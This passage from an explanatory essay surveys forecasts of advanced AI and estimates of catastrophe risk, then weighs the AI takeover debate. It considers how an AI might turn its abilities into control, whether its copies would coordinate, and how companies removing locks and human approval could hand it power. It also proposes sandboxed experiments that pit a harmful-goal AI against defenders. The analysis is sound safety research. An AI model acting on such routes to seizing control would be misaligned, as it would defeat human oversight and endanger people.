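Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In April 2025, a segment of Erdil's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". His latest date is about 15 years earlier than that title implies, if both refer to the same level of ability.

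Few of these forecasts include a probability of catastrophe, but Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if they do so. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more.

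These forecasts are personal judgements by a few people who follow AI closely, several of whom know one another's arguments. They are better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than they are of its exact size. None of the forecasters expects physics or computational complexity to stop AI at the human level.

### What each side would have to show

People who think modest superiority is enough to cause catastrophe would have to show that an AI could turn its ability into control while people still owned the computers. Listing possible methods would not show this, because each method has some chance of exposing the plan. They would also have to show that separate copies of the AI would act together, and that the AI could win against opponents with capable AI of their own.

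People who think resources matter more would have to show that society will keep those resources out of AI's reach. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later guide to their thesis that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. But companies can remove limits such as locks, permissions and human approval to save money. An AI might not have to seize a factory or a weapons system if people had already put it in charge of one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls would be enough if the AI's goals were bad.

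Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could give an AI a harmful goal inside a sealed copy of a company's network, pit it against defenders who have their own AI tools, and vary how much access and computing power each side gets. This would measure how large an advantage in resources the defenders need, much as removing a stronger chess player's pieces measures how large a handicap the weaker player needs. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of AI, since a defence that worked against one might fail against the next.
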